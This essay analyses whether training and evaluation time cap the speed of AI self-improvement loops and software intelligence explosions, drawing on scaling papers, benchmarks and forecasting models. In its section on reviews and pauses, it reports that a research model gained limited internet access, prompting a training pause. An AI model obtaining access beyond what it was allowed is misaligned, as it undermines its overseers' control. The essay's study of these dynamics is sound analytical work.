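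*MLSYSIM* (2026), a newer model of hardware limits, treats the physical layout of the network as a separate limit, because a large cluster may not have enough bandwidth for its communication pattern. Reading the training data rarely slows language model training, which typically needs less than a megabyte of text per second.

### How long companies choose to train

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2018 batch-size paper, gives figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for Anthropic's Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This total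 includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Companies rarely publish how long such runs take, but outside estimates give a rough idea. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained some recent Opus models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 GPUs. He also notes that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, similar GPUs sustained about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. At that speed, a run that used the full 10^26 would take

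10^26 / (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis shows how much shorter the same run could be. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical model with 0.9 trillion parameters, all active for every token, trained on 18 trillion tokens. With batches of four million tokens, training takes about 4.6 million steps.

| What sets the length of a 10^26 FLOP run | Time | GPUs |
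|---|---|---|
| Nesov's estimate of the hardware | 116 days | 25,000 |
| Data movement starts to waste a lot of capacity | 9 days | 320,000 |
| Latency | 4.6 hours | At least 15 million |

No company could use 15 million GPUs for a single run today, so in practice the available hardware limits how short a run can be. A company with several hundred thousand GPUs could finish in under two weeks. If its run takes months, the company has chosen to use fewer GPUs or to train a larger model.

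The research group Epoch AI has studied how long a run is worth continuing. In its simplest model, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and has to use whatever hardware is available at the start. Starting later gives access to better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If hardware per dollar improves at a rate of g per year, a run of length L delivers compute in proportion to

L × e^(−gL)

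A training run that must end by a fixed date gets the most compute from a fixed budget when its length is 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of the compute a dollar buys. With g at 0.281, Epoch AI gets 3.55 years. Its later analysis also counts progress in software, which strengthens the case for starting later and running for less time. If better hardware and algorithms together tripled what a dollar buys each year, the best length would be about 11 months, and with a tenfold annual improvement it would be about five. These figures are upper limits on how long a run is worth continuing, and a company with enough GPUs can choose a much shorter one.

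Epoch AI reports that training runs for notable models have become about 1.2 times as long each year since 2010. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the growth in frontier training compute at 4.2 times a year. Most of that growth must therefore have come from using more and faster chips.

Better algorithms can also shorten training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. On the same hardware at the same speed, that would shorten a 100-day run to about two days. Magic instead went on to train a model with ten times as much compute.

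Companies can also leave time between runs. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run until January 2027, a voluntary delay unrelated to how long the run takes.

### Waiting for episodes to finish

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training system updates the weights before the next round. Each attempt, or episode, is itself serial, because the model generates one token after another, and an agent may also have to wait while a program runs or a website responds.

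Even without long agent tasks, generating the attempts takes a lot of compute. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning took the most compute of any stage because every training step required generating several answers to each prompt. In the simplest set-up, a step lasts as long as its slowest episode plus the time for scoring and updating. More GPUs can run more episodes at once, but they shorten a long episode only if they speed up the generation of each token.

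Figures from everyday use give an idea of the possible delays. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 42 minutes or more, in a passage quoted by Ftrain. If every round of reinforcement learning had to wait for one episode of that length, 1,000 rounds would take

1,000 × 42 minutes ≈ 29 days

This is far longer than the 4.6-hour latency floor for pretraining. Training can still be slow when episodes are short on average, if a few take much longer. If each round has 1,000 episodes and their durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes, the slowest episode in a round would take about 75 minutes, and 1,000 rounds would take 52 days.

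A time limit would help, but the model would get no practice at tasks that take longer. Asynchronous training can update the weights as episodes finish, but some of those episodes will come from an older version of the model. Asynchronous evolution has a similar problem with out-of-date results.

Larger batches can also shorten a run by reducing the number of serial rounds. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have an especially large noise scale, because the environment is random and it is hard to tell which actions led to a reward. If four times as many episodes per round made 250 rounds as good as 1,000, the 29 days would fall to about a week. Extra hardware would save time this way only up to the critical batch size.

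*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller model whose pretraining took about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 20 hours, and an intermediate stage took seven days. Post-training, which included fine-tuning and alignment, took around ten days, about a quarter of the total time, but used less than 2% of the GPU-hours. It took this long partly because it ran on far fewer GPUs, so these figures don't show that post-training had to be so slow.

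Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities despite having nearly the same pretraining loss. A search that changes only the later stages of training, such as one for better reinforcement learning methods, can start every candidate from the same pretrained model. Evaluating a candidate then takes only as long as the later stages and the final test. A change to pretraining itself still needs a new pretraining run.

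### Tests that last for days

The final test can also be long. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents based on 18 language models tried to improve the optimizer used to train a small language model. In the best of 153 attempts, Claude Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the best human result after 24 hours, and 82% after 8.7 days of agent time.

A one-day test would also have ranked some models differently. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had closed 28% of the gap, while Kimi K3, running with Prime Intellect's own agent software, had closed 24%. But Kimi K3 reached 52% after 3.6 days, while GPT-5.6 Sol Pro reached 34% after 3.4 days. Running all the models in parallel saves time, but measuring what an agent can achieve in three days still takes three days, unless a shorter test is used as a stand-in.

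METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that agents complete half of the time, in hours of skilled human work. According to Globaia, this length had reached about 17 hours by April 2026 and was doubling every 129 days, which is about sevenfold growth per year. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

An agent may finish a task in much less time than a person would need. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas almost all turns in Claude Code end within 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because in everyday use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it. But if agents keep working at the same speed relative to people, the running time of tests at the limit of their abilities will also grow about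 sevenfold each year.

Faster token generation would shorten these tests. Dividing the work between several agents, as Zhang and colleagues did with their coding agents, would also shorten them where the task allows it.

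## The argument that evaluation time limits self-improvement

Long tests matter most in a self-improvement loop, where AI systems improve the methods for building their successors, and the successors do the same. If each turn of the loop has to wait for a training run, the loop can't turn faster than training runs finish. The argument has four premises:

1. Each turn of the loop produces changes that developers can judge only by training a model with them.
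2. Such a test takes some minimum time.
3. Later improvements depend on the results of earlier tests.
4. Testing more candidates at once makes up only weakly for having fewer successive tests.

The conclusion is that the loop has a top speed, which more compute does not raise.

That top speed could still be high. Suppose each turn of the loop makes training 10% more efficient. With 90-day tests, the loop turns about four times a year, and efficiency rises by 47% in that year. With nine-day tests, it turns about 40 times, and efficiency rises 48-fold. The argument does rule out a loop whose turns keep getting shorter indefinitely.

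The conclusion is also slightly too strong for the premises. If the gain per turn grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, as in the bounds for blind mutation, adding workers always increases it. The premises therefore support a top speed that rises very slowly with compute, rather than a fixed one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list slow processes as an obstacle separate from a shortage of compute. They consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of these. They write that there is no direct evidence of how much such processes would hold back progress, so the case for each premise rests on indirect evidence.

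### Improvements that need no training run

The best reason to insist on training is that plausible ideas often fail. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked three language models for ideas to improve working programs on eight small machine learning tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62%, and Kimi K3's 52%.

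But many improvements to an AI system don't change its weights. The simplest example is faster code. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the training time of a small language model from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by rewriting the code that runs on the GPUs. When such a change doesn't alter the results of the calculation, timing a few steps is enough to test it.

Changes to the software around a model can also help. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. In one test, they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which reduced the computing time it needed to reach the same results by an estimated factor of 1.38. The 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A small change that made better use of cached prompts cut the model's usage costs about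 fivefold without affecting its performance.

A model can learn from new experiments without any change to its weights if developers put the results in its prompt. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict which changes to an AI system would help most. Across five research settings, records of earlier experiments raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of these settings, the weakest of 13 models did better with the records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62).

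The largest gain of this kind came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute. In their own reconstruction, pretraining became about 2.1 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, so a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress at that rate. Reasoning models need further training, usually with reinforcement learning, and use more compute for each answer, but developers can start from an existing pretrained model.

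These improvements still need testing, and developers may have to run an agent on tasks that last for days to find out whether its new tools help. Gains from a fixed base model may also run out, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated post-training can go. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the total gain from pretraining between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 3,360, much more than the tenfold gain from reasoning. So the premise holds for new architectures, optimizers and pretraining data, but a loop can keep improving in other ways between pretraining runs.

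### How much of the time goes on tests

The least disputed premise is that every test has a minimum duration, because training steps run in order and each takes some time. For large runs, though, that minimum is hours, while companies often train for months.

Testing already takes most of the time in automated research. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) breaks down the time spent by agents that prepare data, train models and submit them for grading. Waiting (mostly for training) and grading took 66% of the elapsed time in a run by GPT-6 Astra and 88% in one by Kimi K3. If all the other work had taken no time, the first run would have been 1.5 times as fast and the second only 1.14 times as fast. The paper-writing agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also spent most of their time on experiments, and only 3% to 8% on revising their work.

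These shares partly reflect how long the agents chose to train. An agent short of time could use smaller models or stop bad runs earlier, at the risk of choosing the wrong candidates. Still, the figures show that faster thinking alone would not speed up this kind of research much.

### Chains and separate gains

Some improvements depend on earlier ones, as nobody could refine the Muon optimizer before someone invented it. But a history of research only shows the order in which people found improvements, and they could have found many of them in a different order or at the same time.

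The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition with an unusually detailed history. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, starting from a baseline of 45 minutes. The last column below is a judgement based on the list's short descriptions.

| Change | New record (minutes) | Speedup | Needed an earlier change? |
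|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 | No |
| Muon optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26 | No |
| Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 | Yes, Muon |
| Several architecture changes | 15.2 | 1.47 | No |
| Muon's extra work shared between GPUs | 13.1 | 1.16 | Yes, Muon |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 12.0 | 1.09 | No |
| Separate input and output embeddings | 10.8 | 1.11 | No |
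| Extra connections between layers, momentum warmup, limits on outputs | 8.2 | 1.32 | Unclear |
| Lower-precision activations | 7.8 | 1.05 | No |

Only two of the nine changes clearly depended on an earlier change. A team that had thought of the other seven at the start could have tested them all in one round, then refined Muon in one or two more rounds.

Each speedup in the table is measured against the previous record, so together they must multiply to the total speedup of 5.8, from 45 to 7.8 minutes, whether or not the gains are independent. Testing independence would require measuring each change alone against the original baseline and comparing the product of those speedups with the speedup from all the changes combined. Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different set of changes and found that the combined gain was about two thirds of the product of the separate gains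 on a logarithmic scale.

A change can even become harmful when combined with another. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of Muon that looked promising because similar changes had helped in other training set-ups. In a set-up that already used Muon, the variant raised the model's error by 0.036 bits per byte, although a forecast based on the most similar past experiments had predicted a reduction of 0.018.

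Parallel tests can detect such conflicts. Nine changes have 512 possible combinations, so 512 workers could test them all in one round. Seventy-seven changes have more than 10^23 combinations, but one large round could still cover all 2,926 pairs. Overlap between improvements therefore reduces the total gain but does not necessarily lengthen the chain.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, according to *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a study by METR. That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or about 4.6% per record. The first nine changes account for half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. As of April 2026, AI agents had set four of the records.

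Evaluation time cannot have set this pace. Even if every record-setting run had lasted the original 45 minutes, 77 of them in a row would have taken 58 hours. Most of the 22 months must have gone into finding ideas, writing code and trying things that failed. AI researchers could do much of that work faster, and evaluation time would then matter more.

If each of the 77 tests had taken three months, the sequence would have lasted 19 years. But much of it ran on short tests, and only the result had to work in a long run. The contributors developed Muon without three-month tests, and the developers of Kimi K2 later used it to train that much larger model.

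The longer history of language models contains fewer, larger steps. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale, while most of the smaller innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. If progress depends on a few big steps, the chain of successive improvements is short, and a wide search has a good chance of finding the next step. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an innovation might reduce performance in a small test, so finding it could take fewer but longer tests.

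### Better proposals in place of more trials

The theoretical argument that parallel compute can't replace serial generations is based largely on searches that change candidates blindly. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, and *TasteVal* measures how much time this saves.

In each of its eight tasks, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. The experiments run one at a time on a single H100, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the GPU time the baseline attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed, so a multiplier of two means the model needed half as much.

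Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did in roughly 17 hours what took the best expert 40. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, so better proposals can evidently replace a good deal of serial depth, at least on tasks of this size. But the best result the models can reach has improved more slowly. Their final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

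Scoring on these tasks is also reliable and typically takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn gave two models only a general description of the goal and withheld the scoring method. The multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Few of the solutions were very original. Among the experts' final submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a method substantially. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. *TasteVal* therefore gives little information about how many tests a new idea on the scale of the transformer would need.

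The best experts also began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a long chain, a model that rarely repeats experiments could build many later steps on a lucky result.

Even a researcher who always proposed the right change would need at least one test to confirm it, and better proposals don't shorten that test.

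### Predicting results

If a model could perfectly predict an experiment's result, nobody would need to run the experiment. Bansal and colleagues tested how close current models come to this. They had language models write and carry out 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and the proposed change.

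For the 269 changes with usable results, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance and got the direction right 82% of the time. It tended to underestimate large effects, predicting a change of about 1.2 standard deviations when the real change was two.

Bansal and colleagues show that, if predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks highest provides on average √R² of the best idea's gain, where R² is the share of variance explained. For Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%. Among 100 normally distributed ideas, the best lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's favourite would lie at

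0.70 × 2.51 ≈ 1.76

The idea the model ranks highest has the same expected score as the best of 16 randomly chosen ideas, so testing it is about as useful as running 16 experiments chosen at random. This saves a lot of compute, but it doesn't save time for a laboratory with 100 free workers, which could test all 100 ideas at once and keep the best. Used this way, prediction reduces the number of experiments needed in each generation but not the number of generations.

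A predictor can still improve each round when workers are scarce. Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of research on a small language model. In each round, 16 new ideas arrived and the predictor chose three from those available. With 244 records from the same training set-up in its prompt, the best idea it found after eight rounds was 15.8% better than without records. With records from other set-ups, the improvement was 11.6%.

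Such records take a lot of compute to collect. Wang and colleagues used 2,653 experiments averaging 65 GPU-hours each. But experiments like these can run in parallel, and a predictor can reuse the results for later models, so broad testing early on can reduce the number of rounds needed later.

Prediction saves time directly when a search acts on the predicted result without waiting for the real one. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to read a program and predict what it would print, including error messages and the final score. A coding agent wrote several candidate programs at each step and used the predictions to choose one. It ran the chosen program only if the prediction was uncertain or indicated a new best score. Otherwise, it moved straight to the next revision.

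The predictions matched the real output for 78% of new programs. On 17 machine learning tasks with a 12-hour limit, agents using the predictor averaged up to 22% higher on the competition leaderboards than an agent without it, and spent less time running programs. But the predictor had learned from nearly 500,000 programs written for the same 17 tasks, so the result doesn't show that it could predict experiments on a new problem.

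Predictions can also reduce the number of workers needed for speculative parallelization, which tests later changes before the earlier results are in. Suppose a predictor guesses each decision to accept or reject a change correctly with probability q. With k workers, the search can test the first change, the second on the assumption that the first guess was right, and so on. A test is useful only if all the guesses before it were correct, so the average number of decisions completed in one round is

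1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1)

With q = 0.82, five workers complete an average of 3.5 decisions per round. Covering every possible outcome of five decisions would take 31 workers. Even with unlimited workers, following only the predicted path would average at most 1 / (1 − 0.82), or about 5.6 decisions per round.

This calculation probably overstates what current models can do. Bansal and colleagues tested single changes rather than sequences of changes, and limited each program to 15 minutes. Half of the ideas were meant to fail, which may have made the direction of the effect easier to guess. And if a failed test gives a researcher the idea for the next one, predicting the failure is not a substitute for running the test.

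Predictions are improving, but fairly slowly. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. The pretraining experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection used models with fewer than 200 million parameters. None of these studies predicted the results of a frontier training run.

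### A limit of time and a limit of compute

Most of the published debate is about limits on compute rather than evaluation time. AI researchers could become extremely numerous and capable but still lack the chips to run their experiments. Tom Davidson discusses this worry in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the formula

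Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of research work. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling however large L becomes. With α = 0.5, that ceiling is

Y_max = 0.5^(1/ρ) × K

Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's speed. Davidson thinks this is implausibly low. He considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research, and even −0.2 would allow a 32-fold speedup. One of his reasons is that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

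In this formula, doubling the compute doubles the ceiling. A limit on time behaves differently, because twice as many chips may only let a laboratory run twice as many tests that all take as long as before. The two limits also respond differently to other changes:

| Change | If compute is the limit | If time is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many chips | Ten times as many experiments | Shorter tests, if more chips can speed up a single run |
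| Algorithms that need half the compute | Twice as many experiments | Tests up to half as long |
| A better choice of which ideas to test | Fewer wasted experiments | Little change if all the ideas could run at once |
| Reliable tests on smaller models | More experiments | Usually shorter tests |

A reply to the compute objection may therefore not answer the time objection. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware. If every improvement required a three-month training run, a year would allow only four rounds, and each would have to provide an 18-fold gain. Nine-day runs would allow about 40 rounds, each needing a gain of about 33%.

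Compute can also limit self-improvement when evaluation time does not. A laboratory with very short tests but few chips could run many generations, but with only a few candidates in each.

### Reviews and pauses

Some delays have nothing to do with computation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. The first review matters more for a self-improvement loop, because a new model can't take over everyday research until it has passed, and the loop doesn't have to wait for the public release.

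Reviews can also interrupt training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. An eleven-day pause would more than double the length of a nine-day self-improvement cycle but add only about 12% to a 90-day cycle.

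eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to the compute used in development. The monitoring needn't add any time if it runs on separate chips alongside training. But more chips can't eliminate the delay when a review has to wait for people to read the evidence and reach a decision.

Reviews don't have to delay every turn by their full length, because a company could start training the next model while it reviews the last one. The model under review couldn't yet help with that work, though. A company can also change its own rules, so these delays slow a particular developer but don't set a minimum time for self-improvement.

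## Models of self-improvement that include training time

A self-improvement loop can speed up in two ways: each turn can gain more, or each turn can take less time. In the simplest model,

speed = gain per turn / time per turn

Gain here is measured as the logarithm of the improvement, so the gains from successive turns add up. Suppose a laboratory tests one candidate per worker each turn and keeps the best. If candidate quality is normally distributed, going from 100 workers to a million raises the expected gain per turn from 2.51 to 4.86 standard deviations, which makes the loop 1.94 times as fast. Halving the time per turn with the same number of workers doubles the loop's speed.

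If one standard deviation is worth about 4% in training efficiency, a year of progress looks like this:

| Workers | Time per turn | Gain per turn | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 days | 10.6% | 1.50 times |
| 1,000,000 | 90 days | 21.5% | 2.20 times |
| 100 | 45 days | 10.6% | 2.26 times |

The model assumes that candidates are independent, scores are exact and later turns have as much variety as the first. It also assumes that extra workers test extra candidates rather than shorten each training run. The result also depends on the normal distribution. With the power law from the earlier comparison of distributions, the same increase in workers would make the loop 28 times as fast.

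### When turns get shorter

If every turn takes 90 days and multiplies efficiency by the same factor, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. Adding workers raises that percentage a little, but it still doesn't increase from year to year.

The picture changes if better algorithms also shorten the next turn. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the total time for any number of turns is less than

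90 + 45 + 22.5 + … = 180 days

If the first turn of self-improvement took 90 days and each later turn took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of turns would fit into 180 days. If each turn were only 10% shorter than the last, they would fit into 900 days. Both results arise because the model sets no minimum time for a turn. In the halving case, the twentieth turn would last about 15 seconds.

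Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a loop of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the times of all its turns add up to a finite total and its gains add up without limit. Even enormous gains can't make up for turns that get shorter too slowly. For instance, if the nth turn takes 90/n days, the loop completes about 30 turns in the first year, 1,900 by the end of the second and 108,000 by the end of the third, but it never completes infinitely many in a finite time. The gains don't have to grow, and can even shrink slowly.

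Ord traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who considered in 1985 what would happen if AI systems did the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord thinks the time per turn is very unlikely to approach zero in practice. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own supporting software, take seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

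Suppose the time per turn halves until it reaches a floor of nine days. The loop would complete about 25 turns in the first year and about 40 in each later year. With 100 workers and the gains in the table, efficiency would rise 12-fold in the first year and then, with the loop at its floor, grow at a steady rate of about 59-fold per year.

A minimum turn length limits the number of turns per year but not the gain per turn. If capability is A and each turn adds A², a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million in five turns, which take 15 months if each lasts 90 days. The average doubling time falls from 90 days in the first turn to eight days in the fifth, even though the turns stay the same length, so a falling doubling time is not evidence that turns are getting shorter.

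Ord thinks a period of accelerating growth is likely to end when turns can't get any shorter. If each turn then yields a constant percentage gain, growth continues at a high but steady rate until capability levels off. He doesn't regard this as safe, because even a loop that only made AI progress ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year. He suggests requiring leading developers to report how long their turns take, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

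### Spending one doubling on shorter runs

Tom Davidson examined how training time would affect a software intelligence explosion in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note. In such an explosion, progress accelerates as AI systems improve AI software, without needing more chips. In this kind of model, software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

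Davidson starts by ignoring training time. His median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, although the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If N is that number and d is how long a doubling would take at the starting pace, software in such a model reaches infinity after

N × d / ln 2

With N = 5 and d = 1 month, this takes 7.2 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so the formula is useful mainly for comparing scenarios.

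Retraining adds a second step to every turn, because the developer has to train a new model with the improved software. To complete a turn in half the time, both steps must take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the time needed for the first step, improving the software. A sixth doubles training efficiency, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

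Retraining slows the process more when acceleration is very fast. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings and make the process take twice as long.

The estimate of five depends on two uncertain quantities, which Davidson and Tom Houlden explain in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The first, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Together they give

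N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, N is 5.6. But 2.5 is close to their median for r only among cases where progress accelerates, which requires r above 1. Their median across all cases is 1.2, which makes N equal to 20. One more doubling would then add only 5%.

The evidence for the value of r is weak. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 to account for better capabilities and post-training, and then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the amount of hardware would stay fixed and improvements get harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that flawed data and models in research on this question are a major reason experts disagree so much.

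### When software outpaces training

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives a much larger delay. It begins just after a company has spent 100 days and 10^29 FLOP training an AI that can do all of the company's AI research. The company then uses half of that compute to look for better algorithms and the other half to continue training the model. At first, algorithms double in efficiency roughly every month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote.

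Better algorithms take time to have an effect because they improve only future training. After 60 days, each unit of training compute is four times as effective as at the start, but the model's cumulative effective training has risen only 1.6-fold. It has risen 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to this total, so the search for better algorithms also speeds up slowly.

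In a second spreadsheet, included for comparison, every new algorithm makes the AI more productive immediately. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity.

| N | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The initial pace of progress also differs between the rows, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of N. Within each row, retraining makes the process about three times as long when the first run lasts 100 days and two to two and a half times as long when it lasts 30 days.

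For N = 3, the theoretical version would predict an increase of only a third, from five months to about seven. The spreadsheet gives 16 or 10 months because its training runs are still long when progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast. Before the speed-up, software doubles about every ten months, so a 100-day run ends long before the software doubles. Afterwards, software could double three times during the same run.

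In the theoretical version, training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. By the time progress was ten times as fast, a 100-day run would take about ten days, and retraining would add little further delay. Davidson therefore considers the spreadsheet more realistic if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theoretical version more realistic if it does so gradually. He concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins, but that this is much more plausible if runs already take a month or less.

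### Four assumptions about training

Both versions require training to run faster when it needs less compute, which gets harder as communication between chips takes up more of each training step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph roughly estimate that a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP is already about eight times the size at which data movement starts to waste a lot of capacity. Davidson's rule that halving the compute halves the training time may therefore overstate the speedup from the start.

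A hard minimum on training time would take longer to matter. In the theoretical version, training runs halve in length with every six doublings of software. Going from 90 days to nine takes 3.3 halvings, or about 20 doublings of software, so software would improve about a millionfold before runs reached a nine-day minimum.

The spreadsheet splits compute equally between research and retraining, and Davidson doesn't report results for other splits. More compute for retraining would get new algorithms into the model sooner but leave less for finding them. The split doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two spreadsheets, because in both, software would initially take 35 days to double if research labour stayed fixed.

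A more favourable assumption is that capability depends on cumulative effective training, including training done before the latest algorithms existed. The assumption fails when a new architecture can't use the old weights. Davidson mentions that the economist Ege Erdil built a version in which every new model must be trained from scratch, but gives no results from it.

The spreadsheet's own numbers show how starting again could slow progress. Suppose the company begins a new model on day 60, when algorithms are four times as efficient, and uses half of its compute to train it. The new model needs

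10^29 / (4 × 0.5 × 10^27) = 50 days

just to catch up with the original one. By day 110, when it does, a model that had trained continuously would have more than 2.5 times as much effective training as the original. The company could also start its new run later, with better algorithms, but would then have to keep using the old model for longer.

The last assumption is about what companies do before AI automates their research. They could shorten their training runs in advance, but on the same chips, a ten-day run has a tenth of the compute of a 100-day run. Unless better algorithms make up the difference, the shorter run produces a weaker model, which might not be able to automate research. A company that doesn't know when automation will arrive therefore has a reason to keep its runs long.

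### Retraining in a probabilistic forecast

Davidson and Houlden included the theoretical version in a larger simulation. It starts with an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation draws thousands of values for the main uncertainties, including the initial speed-up and how much room software has to improve. Retraining turns N into N + 1, as before.

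| Progress at recent rates | Time | Probability without retraining | Probability with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining makes almost no difference, and slightly raises some of the probabilities. One reason is that when progress slows, the developer can let training runs get longer again and use the saved efficiency for better models, so progress slows less sharply.

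These results don't cover the sudden jump in the spreadsheet. The simulation accounts for training time when estimating the initial speed-up, then assumes that training runs shorten in step with progress. It limits how good software can become but sets no minimum length for a training run.

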